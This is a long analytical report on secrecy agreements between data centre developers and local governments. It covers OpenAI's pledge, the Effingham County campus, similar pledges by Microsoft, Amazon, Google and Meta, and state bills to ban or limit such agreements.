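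Once the resident had the document, they could complain to the local contact OpenAI has promised and ask for the officials to be released from the secrecy agreement. Publicity would probably help, especially if the project still needed permits. But the resident probably could not sue OpenAI for breaking the pledge, and a court would be unlikely to overturn a vote just because OpenAI had broken it.

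Lawsuits against public bodies have a firmer legal basis. The plaintiffs seeking to void the Effingham land deal rely on Georgia's open-meetings and public-records laws, which bind the development authority whatever OpenAI promises. They could lose even if the NDAs were unreasonable, because an authority can keep information secret without breaking either law.

Complaining to the county may not help, because the elected commissioners may have no contract to enforce. At a public meeting about the project, an official said that Effingham County had entered into "zero agreements with OpenAI at this time", the Effingham Herald reported. The tax deal belongs to the development authority, a separate body. The official told people who suspected misconduct to contact the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, the attorney general, the district attorney or the state ethics commission. Those bodies could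 investigate officials' conduct, but a company breaking a promise is not in itself official misconduct.

The development authority has a better legal position but less reason to use it, because an agency promoting a project may not want to penalise the company behind it. The authority has argued publicly for the campus and hired help with public relations. Herndon explained that "none of our expertise is in public relations", according to The Current GA (2026).

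Independent checks would help. In July OpenAI promised an annual public audit of its commitments in Effingham County, and Axios reported that the company would pay for the auditor. The Current GA noted that OpenAI did not say when or where the findings would appear. The national commitments include yearly progress reports and independent noise studies, but press accounts do not mention a general audit like Effingham's.

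The promise on NDAs is harder to audit than water use or employee numbers, because an auditor would need every confidentiality agreement that OpenAI and its affiliates had signed with officials, including those for sites that OpenAI decided not to use. OpenAI could remove that need by publishing a list of the agreements it signs under the exceptions. The list would only need to show who had signed, when, and under which exception, and could leave out the protected information.

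### Reactions, and the first tests

The critics quoted in early coverage mostly discussed the name "compute campus" and the opposition to data centres, and said little about the NDA pledge. The complaints from Effingham County over the summer are more useful for judging the pledge, though they predate it.

Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, an environmental group on the Georgia coast, said in July that the main decisions had already been made and that residents were "playing catch up". He blamed a lack of transparency from everyone involved. Frank Durton, who has lived in the county for 50 years, was angry that the county had kept the project "under wraps for so long" and had denied it. Ending NDAs would remove an official's excuse for silence, but it would answer only part of these complaints, because Beauvais and Durton wanted the county to speak up.

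Senator Raphael Warnock's proposed moratorium goes further. His office says a developer would have to meet safeguards on utility bills, transparency and pollution before building, so residents would not have to rely on the developer's good intentions.

OpenAI has responded to this distrust by asking people to judge it by its record. Lehane said in July that the company had to "earn the right to build this". Effingham Herald's *OpenAI CFO* (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, visited the county in October and said that trust would depend on whether the company kept its commitments. This standard is reasonable, but it does little to help the next county, which has to decide what to believe before there is a record to examine.

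The record so far is short. In August, OpenAI had given no details of how it would spend the $80 million it had promised Effingham County, according to The Current GA. By November it had assigned $4.8 million, or 6% of the total, to school meals. This is some progress on a separate promise, but it isn't evidence about how OpenAI uses NDAs.

As of early December 2026, no public case had tested the NDA pledge. The Effingham campus is a poor test because most of the important decisions came before the pledge. The development authority approved the tax deal in July, and the power contract had been approved by late August, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* (2026). The county commissioners voted on the site plan after the pledge, but the project had been public for four months by then, so an NDA could have kept little about it secret.

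Some later decisions in Effingham County could still be informative. When OpenAI announced the project, Georgia Power had not finished planning the transmission routes and said its process would allow for community input. The Georgia Community Compact will be more informative, because OpenAI could use it to state that the NDA promise applies to the campus, release any officials still under an agreement, and agree to a penalty for breaking the promise.

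Only a new site search can properly test the pledge, and the public may not hear of one for some time. OpenAI is reconsidering its plans for 2027, which could delay the next campus. It may also have been talking to other counties before 5 November. If another search took as long as the one that led to Effingham County, talks about a campus announced as late as July 2027 could have started under an NDA signed before the pledge.

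## What Microsoft and other companies have pledged

Microsoft gave up NDAs with local governments in March 2026, almost eight months before OpenAI's pledge, so its promise is the closest precedent for how such a pledge may work. Amazon, Google and Meta have since made similar promises, though they differ on what happens to existing NDAs.

### Microsoft's statement

Microsoft announced its decision on 18 March, according to *Secret's Out* (McIntyre, 2026). The company explained it in a Q&A page, *Putting communities first*.

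The promise applies worldwide and to existing agreements. Microsoft said it was trying to identify every active NDA and would contact the local governments involved to end them. It apparently had no complete list of its NDAs, so a town that signed one years ago may want to write to the company without waiting to be contacted.

Ending an NDA lets officials talk from then on, but it doesn't necessarily make existing records public. Microsoft said it would handle questions about those records case by case.

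Microsoft said it had sometimes used NDAs early in a project to protect commercial information, address security and comply with local regulation and permitting. The last reason is puzzling, because permitting is largely a public process and Microsoft did not explain how secrecy helped. It argued that openness with communities now mattered more, without claiming that any of these reasons had gone away.

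Microsoft, like OpenAI, allows exceptions. When it has to give a local government trade secrets or competitively sensitive information, such as detailed designs and security controls for a building permit, it will "still seek to protect such information from records disclosure" where the law allows. Microsoft is therefore reserving the right to oppose a resident's records request, whereas OpenAI may still ask officials to promise secrecy. Microsoft's examples are fairly narrow, but it could still argue that a water forecast is competitively sensitive.

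Rima Alaily, a senior Microsoft lawyer, described the policy more loosely on LinkedIn, writing that the company would not use NDAs "as a default mechanism" with local governments, according to Virginia Business. That wording would still allow exceptions, so Microsoft, like OpenAI, has stated its promise in both a stronger and a weaker form.

Microsoft also warned that it might not have all the details of a project at the start, because it buys the land before it designs the buildings. So an official who is free to talk may know little beyond the company's name and the rough location. Even that could help residents start asking about water and power before anyone has settled the figures.

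### The reception in Wisconsin

In Wisconsin, where at least five communities had signed data centre NDAs, critics mostly welcomed Microsoft's decision but doubted that a company's promise was enough.

Clint Moses, a Republican state legislator from Menomonie, hoped the rest of the industry would follow. He told Wisconsin Watch that the state still needed his stalled bill because it would bar local governments from signing these NDAs. Microsoft's policy doesn't cover NDAs that towns sign with other companies. One critic pointed out in a WisPolitics report that the company can also drop the policy at any time.

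Bill Lueders, president of the Wisconsin Freedom of Information Council, praised the decision but noted that it came only after the NDAs "blew up in their face". He also wanted local officials to be more open. Randy Meyer, the mayor of Sheboygan Falls and board president of the League of Wisconsin Municipalities, said they often aren't because municipalities need new development to increase their tax revenue and so feel pressure to sign. He said it can also be hard to know when to make a proposal public, but added that there is no real reason for secrecy if data centres are as harmless as the companies say.

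Blaine Halverson, a leading opponent of the Menomonie project, thought a company could give up NDAs and still be secretive. He wanted a promise to communicate freely with residents and answer their questions from the beginning. Microsoft's experience in Caledonia, in the same state, supports his view. GeekWire reported that the company had no NDA there, yet residents complained about secrecy before it withdrew its proposal.

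Shortly before its announcement, Microsoft helped defeat a bill in Washington, its home state, that would have required data centres to disclose more and limit their effects on the environment.

### Microsoft's record since March

Microsoft repeated its promise in Ohio, where its representative told a state House committee that it would not use NDAs or seek property tax abatements for its data centres there, according to Hoodline's *microsoft ditches secret ohio data center deals leaves big tech squirming* (2026). Ohio's legislators can hold the company to that specific statement, but it doesn't show how Microsoft has behaved in negotiations.

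No Microsoft project has yet emerged as a clear example of open negotiation from the first meeting, and no one has produced an NDA that Microsoft signed with a local government after 18 March. Reporters in Atlanta obtained an NDA involving Microsoft from public records, but WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) gives no date for it, so it may well predate the promise. It is also unclear whether Microsoft has ended its NDA with Kenosha.

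It may be too early to judge Microsoft's pledge. In Effingham County, 264 days passed between OpenAI's first meeting with the development authority and the vote on the tax deal. If Microsoft had approached a new county on the day it announced its pledge and followed the same timetable, the vote would have come on 7 December 2026. Without an NDA, residents should hear about such a project well before the vote, but they may not learn how the talks began until somebody requests the records.

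Microsoft's pledge covers only local governments, so the company could sign NDAs with state agencies without breaking it, and a count of local NDAs would miss those agreements. Kertscher (2026), in *Use of NDAs for Wisconsin data centers wider than previously known*, found that the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation, the state's development agency, had signed five NDAs with data centre developers. For three of those projects, no local NDA was known. Some of the five were signed nearly two years before residents heard about the project, according to Kertscher's *State Data Center NDAs Far More Extensive Than Public Knew* (2026).

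### Amazon, Google and Meta

When Microsoft made its promise to Ohio's legislators, Google, Meta and Amazon defended their NDAs before the same committee. All three had changed their position by early December.

Amazon announced on 2 October that it had stopped using NDAs with government agencies on data centre projects. "Government agencies" is broader than Microsoft's "local governments", since it would naturally include a state development agency. However, the BBC described the change as applying to projects in the United States, according to InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026).

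Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) reported that WIRED had found an NDA signed with a contractor on an Amazon project, and that Amazon did not answer when asked whether its NDA policy covered contractors who negotiate for it. Amazon has also not said whether it will release officials from existing agreements. In Orange County, Virginia, ten local officials had signed NDAs for Amazon's benefit. An environmental group obtained the agreements only by suing the county.

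Google's position is less clear. *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026) reported on 22 October that Google had stopped requiring officials to sign NDAs. *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) said Google had "followed suit" after Microsoft, while WSB-TV listed it among companies that would "end or phase out" NDAs. A phase-out could leave some agreements in force for years.

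Levy and Huamani's use of the word "requiring" is weak evidence that Google chose the narrower promise. They used the same word for Microsoft, which had promised to end the use of NDAs, so they may have been summarising several policies in one phrase.

Google's critics want more than an end to NDAs. Kathryn Hoffman runs the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which has sued over two prospective Google data centres. She told Levy and Huamani that she saw more public relations from the company but no greater disclosure of critical details. In Georgia, a water authority released a Google agreement with many pages blacked out. Dropping NDAs would not by itself change what agencies redact from the documents they release.

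Meta, the last to act, declined to comment on Microsoft's decision in March and said in October that it was reviewing its use of NDAs. On 7 December it announced that it no longer required officials to sign them, according to 金融界's *Meta不再要求政府官员签署数据中心项目保密协议，以回应透明度担忧* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Meta also said it had taken steps in recent weeks to end NDAs with the state and local governments where it has data centres, and that it would keep reviewing existing agreements.

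*Facebook owner Meta abandons use of NDAs for AI data center building* (Morales, 2026) described this more strongly, as giving up NDAs altogether. If "no longer requires" is Meta's own wording, the promise is weaker than that. But ending existing agreements is a substantial step, and it affects state officials as well as local ones. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, personally signed an NDA with a Meta subsidiary, Laidley LLC, in April 2024 (Hawkins, 2026, *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta*).

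These companies were under pressure from both parties. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, opened an inquiry into the NDAs of Amazon and three other companies two days before Amazon's announcement. In August the Senate Republicans' campaign organisation had told the technology industry to "fix the toxic brand" of data centres. Amazon is unlikely to have written its whole policy in two days, but the inquiry may have affected the timing of the announcement.

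### The pledges compared

The table includes OpenAI for comparison. "Not stated" means that the company's statement, or the press accounts of it, leave the point open.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Whose NDAs it covers | "Use" or "require" | Exceptions | Where | Existing NDAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18 March | Local governments | Use | Will oppose release of trade secrets and competitively sensitive information | Worldwide | Ending them |
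| Amazon | 2 October | Government agencies | Use | Not stated | United States | Not stated |
| Google | By 22 October | Local governments | Accounts differ | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | 5 November | Public officials | Accounts differ | Security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information | Future US campuses it owns and operates | Not stated |
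| Meta | 7 December | Government officials | Require | Not stated | Not stated | Ending some, reviewing others |

Amazon's pledge is not stronger for listing no exceptions. The company presumably still wants to keep its security layouts and chip designs secret, and a county can't know in advance how it will do that. OpenAI listed its exceptions, so officials can dispute them.

OpenAI's promise is the only one of the five that clearly depends on who will own and operate the campus. Microsoft's has no such condition, so it is easier to apply at a first meeting. OpenAI has also pledged less than Microsoft and Meta on existing NDAs.

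### Paying for power is a different promise

Companies often announce several commitments to communities at once, and these are easy to confuse. For example, a company can pay the full cost of its electricity while county officials still refuse to name it.

Most of these companies promised to pay for power before they gave up NDAs. Microsoft made its power pledge in January 2026 and gave up NDAs two months later, while OpenAI waited ten months between the two. At the end of July, Amazon's Shannon Kellogg told an audience that the company paid the full cost of its electricity (Kellogg, 2026, *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26*). Amazon announced its new policy on NDAs two months later.

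Amazon and Meta each plan to spend $1 billion on host communities over the coming years, and Google says its local programmes will reach the same total by the end of 2027. Sam Burleigh, who is fighting a potential Amazon-backed project in Pennsylvania, called the company's commitments "propaganda".

When a company promises not to seek tax breaks, residents may have less opportunity to object to a data centre. Google says it will pay full property taxes on the land and buildings of all its new campuses, which is good for local budgets. But in Effingham County, where the zoning already allowed a data centre, the tax deal was the main decision that needed a public vote. Early notice is more important on a site like that if the company asks for no tax break.

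In October, Amazon promised to disclose more about its data centres' energy and water use, which addresses the complaint about secrecy more directly. But Amazon would still decide what to publish and when, whereas an official without an NDA can answer whatever a resident asks.

### Oracle, xAI, Anthropic and the developers

Oracle, xAI and Anthropic do not appear in the accounts of NDA pledges by Levy and Huamani or by Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*. This suggests that the three companies had made no prominent pledge by mid-November, but it doesn't show that all three use NDAs.

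Oracle's silence on secrecy agreements matters most for OpenAI because the two companies share several campuses. Oracle and the developer Vantage have taken steps to keep their campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, from raising other customers' bills, but neither is known to have promised anything about secrecy. Vantage did not reply when Wisconsin Watch asked about Microsoft's decision.

The city signed no NDA, but OpenAI's partners on its Wisconsin project signed two confidentiality agreements with a state economic development agency, Saxena reported. Both agreements remained in place after OpenAI's pledge, which does not cover that campus.

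Stacie McDonald of Harry Marketing, which helps developers communicate with residents, told a conference in November that developers want to keep potential tenants, financing and engineering plans private while they compare sites. She doubted that the secrecy works for long, because "all the workers working out there tell the whole town".

Some developers are reconsidering secrecy, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Anita Verma-Lallian, who has data centre projects in Arizona, told Levy and Huamani that hiding a technology company behind a code name and a developer makes people suspicious. But a developer's private contract with its tenant may forbid it from revealing the tenant's name. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI could release their developers from such terms before the first meeting with a town, but none of them is known to have offered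 to do so.

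## State laws and bills that limit these agreements

OpenAI's pledge does not bind Vantage, SB Energy or any other developer, and OpenAI can withdraw it at any time. A state law would apply to all of them. In the first six weeks of 2026, lawmakers in more than 30 states introduced over 300 bills about data centres, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). Lawmakers in more than a dozen states proposed to bar state agencies and local governments from signing NDAs, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed such a measure, as Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*.

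### One ban and many attempts

Delaware's ban, Senate Bill 312, had sponsors from both parties. It passed the Senate 20–0 on 11 June 2026 and the House 37–3 on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The governor had signed it by mid-September, according to *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), an advocates' summary of the session.

The table gives the latest known stage of eight efforts to limit the secrecy.

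| State | Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | SB 312 | Bans NDAs about data centres of 100 megawatts or more | Law |
| Florida | SB 484 | Shortens the time that records can stay secret, without banning NDAs | Law since 1 July 2026 |
| New Jersey | S-4304 | Bans NDAs that keep proposed data centres from public review | Passed the Senate by 29 October |
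| Pennsylvania | Senator Pennycuick's bill | Bans developers' NDAs with state and local governments | Through a Senate committee by 1 October |
| Wisconsin | AB 1036 and SB 969 | Ban NDAs, except to protect trade secrets | Stalled |
| Minnesota | HF 4007 and SF 4548 | Limit NDAs signed by local officials and staff | Did not pass |
| North Dakota | SB 2406 | Bans NDAs and denies permits to companies that sign them | Rejected by the Senate on 3 September |
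| Utah | SB 318 | Bans NDAs and lets residents sue | Died in the Senate |

New Jersey's bill has advanced furthest among those that could still pass. The state Senate passed it days before the November elections, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). It then needed the other chamber's approval.

At the start of October, Senator Tracy Pennycuick's bill in Pennsylvania was heading for a vote of the full Senate, according to *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*. But the state's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and any bill that had not passed by then has to start again in the new session.

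In Wisconsin, Clint Moses introduced his bill in February, according to LegiList's *AB 1036* (2026). The bill stalled, although a Senate committee approved a similar one 4–1 in March, as WisPolitics' *Sen. Jacque* (2026) records. One of Minnesota's two bills reached the House floor that month, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*. Utah's bill never left the Senate Rules Committee.

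These bills differ a good deal in whom they bind and what happens when somebody breaks the rule.

### Who may not sign

Delaware's law bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from entering NDAs that would keep information about an existing or potential large data centre from the public. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) defines a data centre as large if it uses, or is capable of using, at least 100 megawatts. The words "capable of" should stop a company from avoiding the ban by running a large facility at low power for the first year. OpenAI's Effingham County campus would be 32 times the threshold.

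When legislators introduced the bill, WBOC, a local broadcaster, reported that an NDA that breaks the rule is "void and unenforceable". A company could not get an injunction against an official for talking, so an official who signed by mistake is free to speak but does not have to. The legislature's synopsis mentions no penalty for signing and no right for residents to sue. Banning NDAs also does not by itself change what a county may withhold under the public-records law.

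A ban on agreements by agencies and counties might not cover officials who sign as individuals, as state senators did in Louisiana. One Minnesota bill addressed this by defining "local government" as mayors, council members, county commissioners, other elected local officials and every employee of a city, county or town, according to the text from the Minnesota Legislature. The definition left out state agencies, which have signed or arranged many of the NDAs in Wisconsin and Louisiana.

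North Dakota's bill had the broadest definition of an agency. It included the state, its political subdivisions, their employees and elected officials, and any "person or contractor" acting for them, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly. In Effingham County, similar wording would probably have covered Broe, the private company that can sign contracts for the development authority.

Officials may not know that they are breaking a ban on data centre NDAs. The agreement that Beaver Dam's development corporation signed with Balloonist LLC mentioned only a "project". An official in Delaware who signed something similar might keep quiet for months before learning that the project was a data centre and the agreement had always been void, and the company would have lost nothing.

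A state can fix this in two ways. It can ban NDAs for all large industrial projects, as North Dakota's bill would have done, but such a law affects many more businesses and draws more opposition. Or it can require any company asking for secrecy to state in writing whether the project is a data centre and roughly how much power it needs.

### What happens to those who sign anyway

Utah's bill would have required an agency that signed a banned NDA to post it online within 30 days and keep it there for at least five years. Residents could have asked a district court to declare the agreement void or order the agency to post it, according to a summary by the Better Utah Institute. This is the clearest right to sue in any of the bills, but residents could not have challenged an NDA they didn't know about, and the agency that broke the law would have been responsible for disclosing it.

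The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026) also made the secrecy terms severable, meaning that a court would strike them out and leave the rest of the contract in force. If a secrecy clause was part of a larger contract, such as one for water, a town could get rid of the secrecy without losing payments that the company had agreed to make.

Wisconsin's bill would have barred a local government from approving a data centre if the government, the company or the company's agent had broken the ban, according to BillTrack50's *Senate Bill 969*. That would have given developers a strong reason not to ask for an NDA. The bill exempted an agreement whose "sole purpose" was to prevent the disclosure of a trade secret. This exemption is considerably narrower than OpenAI's. An NDA covering both trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information" would not have qualified,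 because competitively sensitive information is a broader category than trade secrets.

North Dakota's bill had the strictest penalties. An early draft from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly would have barred agencies from giving a data centre any licence, permit, zoning approval or tax incentive if its developer had signed a banned NDA. The draft also counted some weaker arrangements as NDAs, including any requirement that an agency get the developer's approval before disclosing information. It might still have allowed clauses that only required notice, such as the ten days' notice Pima County had to give Amazon.

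Beach (2026) reports in *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* that, by a hearing on 1 September, the penalty applied to approvals from the agency that had signed the NDA, and the state could revoke a permit if the NDA came to light later. If these terms had applied in Effingham County, the development authority could not have granted the tax deal, because it had signed the NDA. The county commission is a separate body, so it could perhaps still have approved the site plan.

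A permit penalty does not depend on residents suing, because the agency is supposed to refuse the application. But the people handling the application have to know about the NDA. A state could require developers to list their confidentiality agreements when they apply, and make a false list grounds for revoking the permit.

The North Dakota Senate rejected the bill 32–15 two days after the hearing, according to News From The States' *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote* (2026).

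### Time limits and duties to publish

Florida's legislators initially proposed banning government employees from signing NDAs with data centre developers, but settled on a time limit instead. They removed the ban under pressure from the business lobby, the Miami Herald reported. The Senate was willing to pass the strict transparency rules that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted, but the House was not, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026).

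The remaining provision made a small change to the public-records law. Development agencies in Florida can keep certain information secret for 12 months while a business considers moving to the state or expanding there. Companies could request another 12 months, but the new law ends that extension for data centres, according to Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484*. The law firm says elsewhere in the piece that the law removes the exemption entirely. But Route Fifty reported that companies may still keep their plans quiet for a year, which fits the more limited change.

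A 12-month limit can still leave an agreement in force when officials vote. If the limit had started at OpenAI's first meeting with Effingham County's development authority, it would have had more than three months left when the board voted on the tax deal. In Beaver Dam, it would have ended the secrecy about two months sooner, but still after the council's main votes.

A deadline tied to the vote would be more useful. If Georgia law had ended the secrecy 60 days before any vote on incentives, residents of Effingham County would have learned of OpenAI's plans by 22 May 2026. They could have lobbied the authority's board while the company was still deciding how much to offer. OpenAI would still have had almost seven months of confidential talks, which seems enough to compare sites and secure options on land.

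A deadline only allows officials to speak, so a state that wants to be sure residents get the end user's name, the power and water demand and the tax terms has to require somebody to publish them. California is moving in that direction on water. On 21 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws on data centres, which among other things require operators to disclose their water use, according to *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026). Like the figures OpenAI has promised, these disclosures may come too late for a vote on whether to build.

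Local officials in Georgia already file forms for the state's review of very large developments. If the legislature required officials to publish those forms a month or two before a vote, residents would have most of the figures they need, and the county would have little extra work. The law would need to require the end user's name, because the Effingham form listed only "Octans GA LLC". It would also need a penalty, such as letting a resident ask a court to void a vote held without the forms being published.

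### What OpenAI asks lawmakers for

OpenAI's Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, published the same day as the pledge, asks lawmakers to set narrow limits on when developers can require officials to sign NDAs. It also calls for tax incentive terms to be public and supports repayment when a developer misses its commitments.

OpenAI's proposal on NDAs is weaker than Delaware's law, under which the agency may not sign an NDA that hides information about a large data centre, whoever suggests it. Like the weaker reading of the pledge, the proposal would still let a developer ask for a signature without insisting on one. It also assumes that a developer may sometimes insist. A legislature that adopted this approach would have to define the permitted cases more tightly than the pledge defines its exceptions.

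Even a weak state law would apply to companies that the pledge does not cover, such as BorderPlex and Stack in New Mexico and Vantage in Wisconsin. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want such a law, because it has given up broad NDAs on some of its own projects and its competitors would have to do the same.

OpenAI asks for more openness about tax incentives than Delaware's ban provides. The ban lets officials talk about a tax deal, while a disclosure law would show residents the terms whether or not officials wanted to talk. However, residents would need to see the draft before the vote to argue against a deal.

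Repayments could be large. OpenAI's discount in Effingham County is worth about $58 million a year on average, and the campus must start with at least 400 permanent jobs. If it had only 300 and the law required proportional repayment, OpenAI would owe a quarter of a year's discount, or $14.5 million. That would be a penalty for missing targets, whereas under the early North Dakota draft a developer could have lost its incentives for the secrecy itself, even if it created every job it promised.

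Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026), published in July, treats the industry's NDAs as an abuse that states should stop and argues that communities deserve "a seat at the table". The American Economic Liberties Project (2025) similarly objected to broad NDAs that hide even the end user's identity, and called the system "a corrupt regime of secret agreements". OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, accepts some NDAs as legitimate and tries to limit them. In practice these positions are closer than they sound, because a ban with a trade-secret exemption, like Wisconsin's, also permits a few NDAs. They differ mainly on who has to justify the secrecy and what the company loses if it keeps too much secret.

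### The arguments over a ban

Development officials mainly fear that a state with a ban will lose projects to states without one. Strong opposition from business groups has made the bills hard to pass, according to Miller. Ralph Hennessy, whose board in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, approved Applied Digital's campus, considers NDAs necessary for economic development. Jay Chesshir, who runs the chamber of commerce in Little Rock, Arkansas, has called them "a common practice" that protects a company's private information, according to Quartz.

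There is little evidence either way on whether projects would leave. Delaware's law is only a few months old, and its effect will be hard to isolate even later. In the same session, Delaware created a separate class of electricity rates for very large users, excluded them from a tax credit for new jobs and investment, and required them to produce renewable energy in the state, according to *Legislative Advocacy*. If developers now avoid Delaware, those laws are at least as likely to be the reason.

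Individual projects suggest that the fear of losing developers is exaggerated. Chaska, Minnesota, and West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, both kept their developers without signing NDAs. In North Dakota, Stark Power told residents of Mandan that it did not plan to use NDAs for a data centre there, Beach reported. Few places can supply a gigawatt of power, so a company that finds one is unlikely to leave just because officials refuse to sign an NDA. A threat to leave is more believable when two sites are almost equally good. The threat is also weaker now that Microsoft and Amazon have said they will stop using these NDAs, because a ban would not deny those companies something they still ask for.

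The same change also lets opponents of a ban argue that companies are solving the problem themselves. That argument would be more persuasive if the smaller developers had made similar promises and if somebody could enforce the existing ones.

Others worry that a ban would expose confidential information. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Spotlight PA that disclosure gives insight into a company's business plan. Craig High, the Pennsylvania township supervisor who refused to sign an NDA, replied that secrecy is a way to build "artificial momentum", so that a project is too far along to stop by the time people hear about it.

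North Dakota's governor, Kelly Armstrong, said the bill would have stopped the state-owned Bank of North Dakota from signing a confidentiality agreement with an ethanol plant, though not with a farm, because it covered industrial projects. The bank receives private information when companies apply for loans. He also feared trouble with the consultants who advise the state on investments, since they do not want their competitors to see their analysis.

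These are good objections to a badly drafted ban. Representative Jonathan Warrey, a sponsor of the bill, proposed an amendment that would have allowed NDAs for information that state law already made confidential or exempt from disclosure. The bank could then have kept a loan application confidential. But in a state with exemptions as broad as Kentucky's, an amendment like this would allow NDAs that keep the entire project secret.

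Wisconsin's exemption for trade secrets is safer than a total ban on NDAs. Without an NDA, a company that had shown a cooling design to a county engineer might struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the design secret. An NDA covering only the design would solve this problem without hiding how much water the data centre needs.

Senator Tim Mathern, who introduced the North Dakota bill, proposed exempting public bodies that supply energy, so that a city-owned utility could negotiate privately with a large customer, as an investor-owned one can. The exemption is fair to the utility, but residents of a city with its own power company might have lost access to the figures that most affect their bills. A legislature could let the utility keep its prices confidential during the talks and still require it to announce the expected demand.

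Armstrong also argued that the bill was unnecessary because North Dakota's public-records laws already prevent officials from signing NDAs. But at the same hearing Nick Phillips, an executive at Applied Digital, said his company had legally used an NDA in the state. He said it lasted about six weeks, while the company worked out whether the project was viable, and ended as permitting began. Armstrong and Phillips could both be right if the law only stops agencies from promising to hide public records, because an official could then still promise not to mention a project that nobody had written down.

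Mathern said that residents near Harwood learned of an Applied Digital project just six weeks before the company planned to break ground. He complained that breaking the state's openness laws has very few consequences. Armstrong accepted that enforcement was worth debating. David Tamisiea, director of the North Dakota Catholic Conference, supported the bill because it "has teeth".

The penalty was also what opponents disliked most. Terry Effertz, who runs the industry group TechND, warned that the state could "halt or unwind a project" over what amounted to a paperwork violation. Armstrong thought it made no sense to punish a company because an official had signed something illegal. But the company is often the one that wants the agreement, and it can avoid the penalty by not asking for one. Hennessy said Applied Digital had required the NDAs in Louisiana, according to Michigan Public.

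Effertz has a point about proportion, though, because a state that revoked a permit two years into construction would also hurt workers and suppliers who had no part in the secrecy. A fine, or a new public vote with all the documents available, would be less drastic and easier for a regulator to impose. Companies also take a penalty more seriously if they expect it to be imposed.

A ban could also push the talks into private organisations. Lawyers for the property industry already suggest negotiating through a chamber of commerce, which may not count as a government agency. A definition that includes anyone acting for an agency, as in North Dakota's bill, would cover some of these talks. Companies could also tell officials less once officials can no longer promise secrecy. But companies eventually need those officials' votes, and under a statewide ban no other county in the state could promise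 them secrecy either.

### Cities, counties and Congress

Senator Dale Patten pointed out during the North Dakota debate that cities and counties there can pass their own restrictions, Dalrymple (2026) reported. *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*, from the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, recommends that local governments do so by ordinance. It also suggests that some places consider a wider ban covering all large economic development projects.

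After records revealed the secrecy around "Project Loon" in Hermantown, Minnesota, county commissioner Ashley Grimm proposed barring commissioners from signing NDAs for big data centres. Her colleagues soon rejected the idea at a heated meeting in October 2025, according to Route Fifty (2025).

Even a successful local ban would not bind the state's development agency or an investor-owned utility, and a later board could repeal it when an attractive project came along. But it would be in place before officials first met with a company, and they could point to it when asked to sign an NDA. A county that already refuses NDAs case by case, as Monroe County, Georgia, did with Google, would give up very little by making that refusal a written rule.

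The fear of losing projects to the next town or state is strongest for a county that limits secrecy agreements on its own. A national rule would mostly remove that fear because neighbouring governments could not offer developers more secrecy, though companies could still look for sites abroad. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* proposes that Congress prohibit data centre developers from signing NDAs with state and local governments on large projects.
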